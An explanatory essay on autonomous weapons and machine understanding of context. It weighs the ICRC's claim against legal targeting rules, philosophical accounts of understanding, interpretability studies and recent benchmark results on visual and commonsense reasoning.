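# Whether machines understand context well enough to make targeting judgements

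## The claim and what a decision to attack requires

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Land mines fit this definition, as does the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. The Phalanx entered service with the United States Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, aircraft, radars and warships, in places with few or no civilians. Better sensors and machine learning are making it possible to use them against more kinds of target in more crowded places. Governments have discussed possible limits on these weapons at United Nations meetings since 2014.

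In those discussions, critics of autonomous weapons argue that a machine which matches patterns does not understand context and can therefore make mistakes that no human would, so humans must control the use of force. A leading proponent of this view is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose mandate is to assist and protect the victims of armed conflict. The context of an object or person is the surrounding facts that can change what it is, or what a soldier may lawfully do to it. A person who chooses a target usually knows some of these facts, such as what the place is like, what fighting has happened there recently and how people use the buildings and vehicles.

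### Where the claim comes from

Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, made the argument in *Operationalising human control*, an undated article for the website Grounded Curiosity. An algorithm trained on images of certain objects may recognise them in a new image, she wrote, but it "does not understand meaning" and so "can make mistakes that a human never would", such as classifying an object as something completely different. She urged armed forces to treat machine learning in weapons with extreme caution, and argued that law, ethics and military efficiency all require human control.

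Her wording follows the ICRC's technical report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which grew out of a round table with independent experts in June 2018. According to its executive summary, machines "have no understanding of meaning or context". The chapter on computer vision gives the example of an algorithm that may find the cat in a picture but has no concept of a cat as a mostly domesticated, carnivorous animal that hunts at night and sleeps most of the day. It could therefore label a cat as a football. An algorithm trained on pictures of cats on chairs might find cats only on chairs, or label a chair as a cat. The ICRC gave no source for these errors. The real incidents in the chapter are accidents with self-driving cars and experiments in which researchers deliberately altered objects to fool a classifier. The ICRC accepted that algorithms may sort a set of test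 images faster and more accurately than people can, but thought the underlying problem remained.

Neil Davison, who prepared the 2019 report, co-wrote *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison et al., 2020) with colleagues from the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). This second report applies the same point to combat. It states that autonomous systems may outperform people at simple perceptual tasks in narrow circumstances but struggle to recognise intent or context, and illustrates this with a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank. A footnote cautions that terms such as "perception" and "understanding" refer to technical characteristics of machines, not to human cognition.

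The ICRC has since changed the emphasis of its argument. In the executive summary of its current position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), it argues that the user does not know what the weapon will strike and that legal rules presuppose human judgement in a specific situation. The summary no longer mentions mistakes that a human would never make. The older idea still appears in the body of the paper, where the ICRC writes that an autonomous weapon cannot reliably interpret context or resolve ambiguous gestures.

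### Three statements in one sentence

Defina's argument joins three statements that can be true or false separately:

1. Machines make errors that people never make.
2. They make those errors because they lack understanding.
3. Humans must therefore control attacks.

Comparing the mistakes of machines and people on the same material would test whether machines make errors that people never make. For any given kind of machine error, one well-attested human example is enough to refute the claim that people never make it.

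Lack of understanding is one proposed cause of the errors, but there are others. A classifier that finds cats only on chairs may simply have had too few training pictures of cats elsewhere. Engineers use the term distribution shift when the data a system receives in use differ from its training data. More pictures of cats on floors might fix the fault without giving the program any concept of a cat.

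The claim that humans ought to keep control can be defended or rejected on grounds other than whether machines understand context. Boulanin and colleagues found two schools among the experts at a workshop in June 2019. One held that technology sets the only limit, so a more sophisticated weapon needs less control by its user during an attack. Its members can accept that today's machines make strange errors because they lack understanding, and still expect the need for close control to fade. The other school held that the law requires the people who plan and carry out attacks to make judgements about context and value, whatever the machine can do. For them, human control would still be needed even if machines stopped making strange errors. In practice, both schools accepted limits on the weapon's settings and surroundings, and some form of human supervision.

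### How a classifier turns pixels into scores

A classifier is a program that scores an input, such as an image, for each of a set of categories and assigns it to one of them. The program receives a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for the brightness of red, green and blue, so a small image of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers.

Training usually starts with people labelling a large collection of images by category, such as truck, bus or tank. The program multiplies each image's pixel numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes them through further layers of the same kind until one number per category remains. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless. After each batch of images, a training procedure compares the outputs with the human labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights fit the training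 images well. The developers then test the program on images they kept out of the training. In most civilian applications, according to the ICRC's 2019 report, training stops before the program goes into use.

Suppose the finished program produces the raw numbers 4 for truck, 2 for bus and 1 for tank. A standard formula, the softmax, converts these into shares of a whole. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each number, which gives 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each result by their sum, 64.7. The resulting scores are about 84 percent for truck, 11 percent for bus and 4 percent for tank.

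These percentages add up to 100 across the categories the developers chose, so a picture of a tractor would also come out as some mixture of truck, bus and tank. A score of 84 percent means that the label is right 84 times in 100 only if the developers have checked the scores against real outcomes, and only while new images resemble the ones they checked. The ICRC raised this problem using the example of a self-driving car that identifies an object as "89% stop sign". It asked what that figure means for reliability, whether 99.9 percent would be enough, and how anyone could be certain of having reached it.

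### How a weapon matches a reading to a target profile

A target profile is the set of sensor readings that makes an autonomous weapon treat something as a target. Richard Moyes gives the fullest account in *Target profiles* (2019), written for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. He describes a three-stage process in which a sensor produces data about the surroundings, an analysis compares the data with the profile, and the weapon applies force if they match.

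An anti-personnel mine is the simplest example of this process. The sensor is a pressure plate, the analysis is the compression of a spring, and the profile may be "weight greater than 10kg". An anti-vehicle mine works the same way, with a threshold of, for example, 150kg. The anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but a farmer or a cow will also set it off. Other weapons use the heat-shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of a missile. Many air-defence systems fire when an incoming object is within a certain speed range and on a certain path.

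Most existing autonomous weapons use simple rules of this kind and no machine learning. A classifier can do the analysis instead, and the target profile might then be a score above 90 percent for "armoured vehicle". Raising the threshold makes the weapon miss more real targets, while lowering it makes the weapon strike more things that are not targets. Moyes adds that machine learning brings its own difficulty, because people may be unable to find out which features of an object trigger recognition, and so cannot foresee what else will trigger it.

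In every version the profile only approximates what the user intends. The weapon "simply attacks the source of certain patterns of sensor data", as Article 36 puts it. Moyes imagines a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles with a weapon that homes in on the heat of any vehicle engine. If three armoured vehicles and nine civilian cars are in the area, and the weapon is equally likely to meet any of them first, a single shot has a one in four chance of hitting an armoured vehicle. If it hits a car, the weapon has still worked as designed, because the car fits the profile.

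### What the label "truck" leaves out

The ICRC's 2026 paper gives an example in which a truck can match the target profile without being one the attacker intends to hit. Enemy soldiers are using repurposed utility trucks, and civilians are fleeing in trucks of similar shape. A drone's camera might pick up one of these trucks at dusk, with a dozen people in the back, and a classifier might return "truck, 97 percent". The label would be correct, but it would leave out who the passengers are, whether they carry rifles or bedding, where the truck came from and who is walking beside it. An attack on one truck can be lawful and an attack on another a crime, even when their images are almost identical.

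Some of the missing facts are in the picture, and a program with richer output might recover them. Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text, can describe a picture and answer questions about it. Other facts are not in any picture, such as that the army requisitioned the truck yesterday or that a village down the road is evacuating. A human analyst with only the same image would lack them too. An error about the truck may therefore come either from missing information or from a failure to understand the information available.

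### What the law requires

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, makes those facts decisive. The rule of distinction permits attacks only against combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities and military objectives. Tanks and warships are military objectives by nature. A utility truck is normally a civilian object and becomes a military objective only through its use, and only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A truck carrying soldiers to the front qualifies only while it does so. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, an object that normally serves civilian purposes is presumed civilian if its status is in doubt. Soldiers can also lose their status as targets, because the law protects anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness.

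Even an attack on a truck full of soldiers may be unlawful, because the rule of proportionality prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. If the truck is passing through a column of refugees, someone must weigh the likely deaths among them against the value of stopping the soldiers. Boulanin and colleagues point out that neither is easy to quantify and that there is no fixed rate for converting one into the other. Statistical tools can help estimate the harm, but many experts hold that such tools cannot replace the judgement itself.

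The rule of precautions in attack governs how people make these judgements. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that they were wrong. For the truck, this could mean following it for longer, comparing the image with other intelligence, or waiting until the road is clear.

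Sari breaks verification down into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and establishing which individual object is about to be attacked. The duty to verify applies to that individual object. Even if mobile rocket launchers in general are military objectives, the attacker must still establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. In planned operations by the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), staff locate and describe a possible target, check the quality of the intelligence, review whether an attack would be lawful and rank the target against others. Before firing, the operators must confirm that the object they have found is the one their headquarters validated. An autonomous weapon takes over the end of this process by finding the individual object that fits the category and profile its operators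 chose.

Lawyers disagree about when the duty to verify a target must be met. According to the ICRC, the user must assess the lawfulness of every possible strike before activating the weapon, which is feasible only under strict limits on its targets and surroundings. Sari replies that nobody can complete the verification at that point, because the weapon has not yet found the particular object to verify. On his reading, part of the duty remains to be met while the weapon searches, so how well the machine matches targets directly affects whether the attack meets the legal standard.

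### Three senses of "understanding"

Both sides in the dispute use the word "understanding" freely, but it has at least three senses, which lead to different tests. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that philosophers and computer scientists have no agreed framework for the question.

In one sense, to understand is to perform reliably in new situations. A machine understands trucks in this sense if it judges them correctly in weather, countries and circumstances absent from its training data. Trials can establish this without examining how the machine works. Some people think that only reliable performance matters. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which argues against them, calls them "indifferentists" because they do not mind how a model produces its outputs as long as it produces the desired ones.

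Understanding can also mean having an internal model of causes and purposes. Such a model would connect the truck with reasons for a journey and with what would probably happen if soldiers were on board. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer proposed an account like this in 2023. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as the view that understanding is causal knowledge about concepts, which are internal mental models of the outside world and the self. To test for this kind of understanding, researchers can examine a system's internal representations, or change one relevant fact and see whether the answer changes as it should. A system may pass such tests only in part. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* defends the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, which holds that deep learning systems often do understand something of their subject but fall short of the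 ideal of scientific understanding, partly because their knowledge is only weakly unified.

Finally, understanding can mean grasping meaning as a person does. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book for manipulating the characters. He answers flawlessly without understanding what he writes. Stevan Harnad recast the problem in 1990 as symbol grounding. In his comparison, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells, a person who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The dictionary defines words only with other words, and for these to gain meaning, some must be connected to perception or to interaction with the world. Researchers remain deeply divided over whether today's language models grasp meaning as people do.

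The ICRC's argument can prove different things depending on which sense of "understanding" it uses. The cat example in the 2019 report includes facts about what cats are and do, which suggests the sense is having an internal model, and a machine without such a model could well make errors. If a machine only lacks a personal grasp of meaning, that gives no reason to expect any particular error, since the man in Searle's room makes none. That lack is more relevant to a moral objection that Boulanin and colleagues also report, which is that humans must remain the ones who decide to kill because only humans can engage in moral reasoning.

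## The Obama photograph and whether models can read a scene

On 9 August 2010 Marvin Nicholson, a White House aide, weighed himself in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas in Austin while Barack Obama stood behind him and jokingly put a toe on the scale. Pete Souza photographed the moment, as Eversberg (2024) recounts in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in computer vision at Stanford University, used the picture in a blog post, *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (2012), to show how far machines were from understanding an image as people do.

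### What the joke requires

Karpathy tried to write down everything a viewer works out in the half second before laughing. His list includes the following:

- There are three mirrors in the scene, so some of the people are reflections.
- A man is standing on a scale. The scale covers only a few white pixels that blend into the background, and a viewer finds it mainly from the man's pose.
- Obama's foot is pressing on the scale, which measures force, so the reading will be too high.
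- The man does not know this. He cannot see behind himself and is unlikely to feel such a slight push.
- People are self-conscious about their weight, so in a few seconds the number will confuse him.
- The people in the background foresee his confusion and find it funny.
- The prank is a little funnier because the president is playing it.

Karpathy also wrote that the group was in a hallway, but they were in a locker room. He understood the human side of the scene but mistook the location because there is little sign of it in the picture without the caption. His mistake doesn't affect the joke, but a soldier who mistook a school corridor for a barracks corridor would be making the same kind of error.

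In the standard computer vision tests of 2012, a program chose one label for a whole image or drew boxes around the objects in it. Karpathy concluded that "we are very, very far and this depresses me." He doubted that more data and cleverer training would be enough for a program to understand the joke in the Obama photograph, and suspected that a machine might need a body and years of experience of the world.

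Boulanin and colleagues reprinted the photograph eight years later in their report for SIPRI and the ICRC. They wrote that current technology could recognise the smiles, and perhaps the reflections, but not why people were smiling, because that takes implicit knowledge which is "really hard to code". They concluded from this and other limits that in most foreseeable combat a human would at least have to supervise an autonomous weapon and step in when it met something it could not handle.

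The example makes sense because decisions to shoot often depend on what another person knows. A driver who does not slow down when nearing a checkpoint may be planning an attack, may not have seen the soldiers, or may have mistaken a raised hand for a greeting. To tell these apart, a soldier has to work out what the driver can see, much as a viewer of the photograph works out what Nicholson can see.

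### What models do with the photograph now

Software learned to handle pictures like this one without anyone coding in the implicit knowledge. Flamingo, a vision-language model that DeepMind presented in *Flamingo* (2022), was an early example. Its vision encoder turns a picture into a grid of numerical features, and another part condenses the grid into a small, fixed number of units that a language model can take in. The language model then draws on those units to predict text one word at a time. The training material included 1.8 billion captioned pictures, as well as web pages that alternate text and images, according to *Flamingo*, a lecture at Yale University (Azerbayev, 2023). Training adjusted the model's weights to predict the text that went with the images, so anything it learned about scales, pranks or embarrassment had to come from that material.

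In May 2022 Roman Ring, a researcher at DeepMind, published a conversation in which Flamingo answered questions about the Obama photograph. The Decoder reported in *Deepmind gives a taste of Google's possible answer to ChatGPT* that Karpathy called it "not exactly convincing, but cute". He objected that some of the answers were wrong or imprecise and that the questions steered the model heavily. He could not tell whether Flamingo had understood the joke, though he thought it was on track to. The leading models of 2026 do not need steering. When asked what is funny about the picture, they point to the foot, the man who has not noticed it and the bystanders who have.

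This proves little, however, because the photograph and its explanation have appeared together on the web since 2012. Azerbayev's slides reprint the beginning of Karpathy's list, Eversberg's article retells the joke, and the SIPRI report puts the picture and explanation in a single box. DeepMind scraped Flamingo's data from millions of web pages. It removed overlaps between the training data and its evaluation datasets, but that would not remove a famous photograph outside those datasets. A model trained to predict the text near an image can learn the explanation along with the picture.

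A small calculation, with invented numbers, makes the difficulty clear. Say that a model able to work out the joke from the image would explain it correctly 95 times in 100, and that a model which merely reproduces a remembered explanation would do so just as often. The ratio of the two rates is 1, so a correct answer is no evidence for either possibility over the other. On a new picture with a similar joke, the model that relies on memory might succeed only 10 times in 100. The ratio is then 9.5, and a correct answer counts for a good deal. (None of this shows that current models fail to understand the photograph. It only means that the photograph has stopped being a useful test.)

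One remedy is to alter the picture, by lifting Obama's foot off the scale or adding a mirror that shows Nicholson the foot, and ask the model what the scale will read and whether the number will surprise Nicholson. The reading should be correct if the foot is lifted, while with the mirror it should still be too high but no longer surprise him. A model that was only recalling an explanation of the original photograph would give the same answer to every version.

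### Tests on new scenes

Researchers were altering scenes in this way long before the models performed well. For *We Are Humor Beings* (2015), they collected funny cartoon scenes and changed as few objects as possible until the scenes stopped being funny. The two scenes in each pair look almost the same but differ in meaning. The paper discusses the incongruity theory of humour, which holds that a joke first violates the viewer's expectations and then makes sense under a new reading. If that theory is right, a program needs expectations about how things normally go in order to find the joke.

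*Who is Mistaken?* (2016) tested whether a program could recognise that someone in a scene has a false belief, which is the feature of the Obama photograph that matters most at a checkpoint. Given a series of drawn frames, the program had to identify who was mistaken, and when. It was right about a man whose chair a girl was about to pull away. In another scene, a man hid a piece of corn under a pillow to trick a girl, and the program wrongly identified the man as mistaken. The researchers suspected it had learned that a person is probably mistaken if somebody is doing something behind them. That rule alone would give the right answer for the Obama photograph. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, meaning that it gives correct answers as long as the test resembles the training material.

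Researchers often use *The New Yorker*'s caption contest to compare models with people. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) asked models to pick the right caption for a cartoon out of five. People were right 94 percent of the time, and the best model that worked from the images was right about 62 percent of the time. GPT-4, a language model given a written description instead of the picture, reached 84.5 percent. GPT-4 also wrote explanations of the jokes, which three annotators compared with explanations written by a person. All three preferred GPT-4's version in only 8 of 130 cases, and the researchers disagreed with them about at least one of the eight. In that cartoon, children are walking on the ceiling and their teacher complains that they no longer respect the law of gravity. GPT-4's explanation began well but ended by suggesting that the children's respect for gravity probably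 depends on the teacher's training. The researchers thought the annotators might have skimmed the end. The models tested are now several generations old.

*MuMA-ToM* (2024), by Haojun Shi and colleagues, tests whether models can infer intent. Its household scenes were generated in a simulator, so the clips were not already on the web with an explanation attached. In a typical scene, one person is looking for something and another moves it or says where it is. The model must judge whether the second person was trying to help, which depends on what each of them believed about the other. People answered 93.5 percent of the questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best general-purpose model at the time, answered 56.4 percent correctly. A system that first extracted the actions and then calculated which goals and beliefs would best explain them reached 76.6 percent. These results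 are from 2024, and later models are much better at reasoning.

More recent studies of visual humour are hard to compare with human performance. *CaRGo-T* (2026) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reason through a joke's premise, punchline and irony before explaining it. With two worked examples in the prompt, this method scored an average of 0.391 out of 1, compared with 0.384 for a simpler prompt. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the model missed the joke, because the score measures how closely its wording resembles a reference answer. For a picture about high heels, the reference answer is that wearing them for fashion causes the user a lot of physical discomfort. The answer "people give up comfort to look good" would explain the joke correctly but share hardly any words with the reference.

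Jokes also depend on local knowledge. In *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a study of memes in Bangla, one meme uses a picture of Obama hanging a medal on himself to make fun of someone who brings breakfast home and ends up eating it himself. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 described the medal and the self-praise. Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, produced a story about a guest and a good mask. The study lists both answers among its examples of failure, but only GPT-5.2's is recognisably about the picture. A general verdict on what "machines" understand would hide such differences between models, which matter a great deal when choosing one for a weapon.

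None of these results measures how well models from late 2026 infer intent in new scenes. Given the trend, the 2024 gap has probably narrowed, but anyone claiming that it has closed, or that it never will, would need to test models on such scenes.

### An earlier test of common sense

Language models have already beaten one test that its designers expected to require real understanding. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed it in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who had used a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun about forty years earlier. A typical Winograd schema asks what is too big in the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The two versions differ by only one word, so a program should have to use some knowledge of how objects fit into each other rather than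 rely on word association.

The best program in a 2016 competition got 58 percent of such problems right. By 2019 language models were scoring about 90 percent, and researchers began to ask whether the sentences contained giveaways after all. One group wrote a much larger collection, WinoGrande, and filtered out items that a program could solve from statistical associations. The best system scored 79 percent on it, against 94 percent for people. GPT-4 reached 87.5 percent in 2023. So part of the early success came from shortcuts, but within four years a model had nearly matched the earlier scores without them.

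After that, some models still got questions wrong when the answer depended on an unstated fact. In early 2026 people online were asking chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. In one user's trial, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro said to drive, since the car has to be there. GPT-5.2 said to walk, even on a high reasoning setting. When the user added that the car was at home, it changed its answer to drive. It could evidently use that fact but had not supplied it. OpenAI has released stronger models since, and one user's trial is thin evidence about any of them, but the error is a useful example. A model could make the same kind of mistake with a report that leaves out what everyone on the spot takes for granted.

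### Whether passing would show understanding

In a textbook chapter on computer vision, Kreiman describes what he calls the Turing test for vision. A person may choose any image and ask any question about it, such as whether it is funny or whether a friend in it looks happy. If nobody can tell the machine's answers from a human's, then judged by its behaviour, the machine interprets images as people do. The test concerns reliable performance, and several philosophers and linguists have argued that even a perfect score would leave out what matters.

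John Searle's Chinese room, from his article *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is the best-known argument of this type. Searle argued that a program manipulates symbols according to their shape, whereas a mind attaches meanings to them. Because manipulating shapes cannot produce meaning, he concluded, running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are. Many critics responded that the man who follows the rule book in the room is only one component, and that the whole system of man, rule book and paper might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not know what any of the characters meant.

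Other critics proposed giving the program cameras and limbs, so that its symbols would be connected to things. This objection comes closest to describing a vision-language model. Searle replied that the man would receive the camera's signals as more symbols to look up. His reply relies on the intuition that if the man does not understand, nothing else in the arrangement does, and many people do not share it. The dispute is about grasping meaning as a person does, and neither position predicts particular errors.

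*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, argues that a system cannot learn meaning from words alone, and its argument predicts mistakes. The paper defines meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. In its thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands but is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the two. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander, under attack from a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can offer nothing useful because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

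This has fared badly as a forecast, because today's models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. Defenders can reply that an octopus that has read much of the internet has read about bears, so a good answer doesn't prove that it knows what a bear is. But then it is unclear what failure the argument predicts. Bender and Koller also restricted their claim to systems trained on text alone. A vision-language model has been trained on pictures of bears too, though it has never encountered one. The remaining argument, much like Searle's, is about meaning in the personal sense. Its practical warning about performance is that good small talk is poor evidence of how a system will handle an unfamiliar emergency.

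Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer surveyed the dispute in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023). They cited a 2022 poll of 480 researchers in language processing, who split 51 to 49 on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some nontrivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer were wary of judging machines by tests made for people. In one of their examples, a language model did nearly as well as people on a test of picking the unstated assumption that makes an argument work. Other researchers then found that words such as "not" tended to give away the right option, and when they rebalanced the questions, the model did no better than chance. A person who passes such a test has very probably followed the argument, but for a machine this has to be checked. Mitchell and Krakauer thought that large models might turn out to have a form of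 understanding unlike the human one, with its own strengths and weaknesses. They are concerned with whether a system has an internal model of concepts and causes.

### What researchers find inside the models

Researchers have direct evidence on this point because they can examine the numbers a model computes between input and output. One method is to train a small extra program, called a probe, to read a particular fact from those numbers. A probe may pick up information that the model never uses, so the more convincing experiments also change the numbers and check whether the output changes to match.

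In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas gave language models short texts in which someone pours and drains coloured liquids or moves about in an adventure game. Probes of the models' internal numbers could often recover the state of an object after each step, such as which beaker was now empty. When the researchers edited those numbers, the model tended to continue the text as if the situation had changed to match. Kenneth Li and colleagues got a similar result with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a model only on lists of moves, and it developed an internal record of the board. When they flipped a disc in that record, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

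The study closest to the Obama photograph is *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues. In their stories, two characters each put a drink into a container, and one of them may or may not be able to see what the other does. The researchers asked a language model, Llama 3, what each character believed was in each container. They then swapped internal signals between stories to trace how the model linked a character, an object and its contents, and how a sentence saying that one character could see the other changed the answer. The stories were simple and in text, so the result does not show that a model can follow lines of sight in a crowded photograph. But the model kept track of who knew what through a mechanism that researchers could locate, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that machines have no understanding of context at all.

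Such internal models can be badly incomplete. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). The models almost always proposed legal turns, so they appeared to know the streets. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the models' answers, it contained streets that do not and could not exist. Some of the models failed badly when detours forced them off the usual routes. The Fractured Understanding Hypothesis describes this kind of weakly unified knowledge.

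### Which kind of understanding a targeting error depends on

The people in the truck need the weapon to classify them correctly, which is a matter of reliable performance. The system's internal model matters because trials cannot cover every situation a weapon will meet in war, where places are unfamiliar and the other side is trying to deceive the sensor. The model gives a reason to expect that good results will, or will not, carry over to new situations. A system that has learned that trucks with a canvas cover are military will do well until refugees put up a canvas cover against the rain. A system that represents what the truck is for has a better chance of classifying them correctly, but, as the Manhattan routes show, a commander cannot tell from a high score which kind of system he or she has. Whether the system grasps meaning in the personal sense makes no difference to such errors.

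The ICRC's 2019 statement that machines have no understanding of meaning or context fairly described the classifiers then in use, and it still fits a mine or a weapon that homes in on engine heat. It is too strong for the best vision-language models of 2026, if understanding means having some internal model of a situation. But a large model's ability to explain a prank does not carry over to a small classifier in a drone, and a model trained mainly on ordinary web images faces a distribution shift when its input is grainy infrared video from a height of several thousand metres. An armed force that wanted to rely on a machine's judgement of intent would need to test it on altered scenes recorded with the weapon's own sensors, and to compare its results with those of trained soldiers judging the same recordings.

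## Errors on easy questions in Humanity's First Exam

The Obama photograph tests whether a machine can work out what people are thinking. Models also sometimes get much simpler questions wrong, such as how many mugs are on a table, and these errors seem closer to the ones Defina says a human would never make. Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 such questions in *Humanity's First Exam* and put them to 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

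### How the researchers chose the questions

About 58 percent of the questions include a picture. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them (four). Another shows a neon sign with letters in different colours and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word (green, yellow, white, blue and blue). The other questions are text only, with tasks such as putting a list in order or following an awkward formatting rule.

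The questions come in families of four, and those in the same family require the same skill. The other three questions in the neon sign's family also show coloured words, and ask for the colours of the second letters, the vowels or the second consonants.

In May and June 2026, the researchers tried each candidate question for Humanity's First Exam four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. Each question also had to be easy to explain, solvable with common sense or plain eyesight, and shocking for a leading model to fail. The three variants in each family had to pass a similar test on seven models.

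To check that the questions were easy for people, the researchers gave the original question from each family to four testers, who had pen and paper but no calculator, search engine or AI. Across 315 candidate families, 80.3 percent of the testers' answers were right. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four testers solved the question, and another 115 because of ambiguities and other faults. On the remaining 136, the testers had been right 90.8 percent of the time. They typically took about a minute to answer a question with a picture.

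The researchers threw out every question that all five models answered correctly four times in a row, so the scores do not show how often models fail on easy questions in general. The error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably much lower. The selection also inflates the human score of 90.8 percent, because the researchers removed questions that two or more testers got wrong and then calculated the score from the same answers. The exam is good evidence that models fail some questions most people find easy, and of how they fail them. The researchers finished writing the questions before 16 of the 18 models came out, so they did not write the exam around those models' mistakes.

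### Average accuracy and consistency

Suppose a system is right 97 percent of the time, and an error on one question makes an error on the next no more or less likely. The chance that it gets five variants of a question all right is 0.97 to the power of five, or about 86 percent. So one set of five in seven will contain an error, even though the average looks excellent. (This is an illustration, and the exam uses a stricter rule.)

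Kelly and colleagues asked each model every question six times. A family's score is the chance that all 16 answers are correct when four of the six answers are drawn at random for each of its four questions. If a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth correctly five times out of six, the family scores one third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four answers to the fourth question leave out the wrong one.

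The five best models got 96 to 98 percent of single answers right but averaged 85.8 percent under the strict rule. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest under the strict rule, at 92.4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 percentage points on single answers and by 29.4 points under the strict rule.

The best models did better than the testers on single answers. Nobody measured how consistent people are, because the testers saw only one question from each family and answered it once. A person who was right 90.8 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all four variants right 68 percent of the time.

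If a system with 97 percent accuracy made independent errors, it would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61 percent of the time. The leading models do much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.8 percent of single answers right and has a 97.5 percent chance of answering a question correctly four times out of four. Its results rarely change between attempts, and it gets about 2 percent of the questions wrong nearly every time. Other models are less consistent. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall under the strict rule came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it failed only sometimes.

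This difference would matter in a weapon. If a classifier's errors are random, its designers can remove most of them by running it on many frames of video and taking the most common answer. An error that recurs every time will remain unless something in the picture changes. Adding a second model from another company would not always help either. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three questions produced only 11 failures in total.

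### Two earlier tests and how fast scores have moved

Questions chosen because models fail them are bound to make models look bad. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) avoided this problem by basing its 388 picture puzzles on children's textbooks and tests of visual development. In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview switched lines at a crossing and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins. It was still the best model in the study, answering 49.7 percent of the puzzles correctly, while sixteen adults averaged 94.1 percent. The researchers also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children from one school, and most of the models scored below the average three-year-old.

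Like the Google researchers, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) built *Blind-Spots-Bench* from questions that models had failed. In October 2025 they asked students on a graduate AI course in Switzerland for questions that looked easy for people but that chatbots of the time got wrong. They published results on 235 questions in July 2026. GPT-5.5 got 84 percent of the text questions right but only 58.7 percent of those with a picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 83.3 and 66.9 percent. No model got more than about 57 percent on counting objects in pictures. There were only 43 picture questions, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The researchers did not test any people on the questions.

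Scores on all three tests have risen quickly. Kimi, a Chinese AI developer, published the newer BabyVision result in the table alongside its model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The models in Kimi's comparison could run Python code, for instance to enlarge part of a picture. The models in the January study could not, so some of the gain may come from the tool.

| Test | Older OpenAI model | Newer OpenAI model | People |
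|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision | GPT-5.2: 34.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.9%, with Python | 94.1% |
| Blind-Spots-Bench, picture questions | GPT-5: 37.8% | GPT-5.5: 58.7% | not measured |
| Humanity's First Exam, single answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: 87.2% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 97.8% | 90.8%, original questions only |
| Humanity's First Exam, strict rule | GPT-5.6 Sol: 54.2% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 92.4% | not measured |

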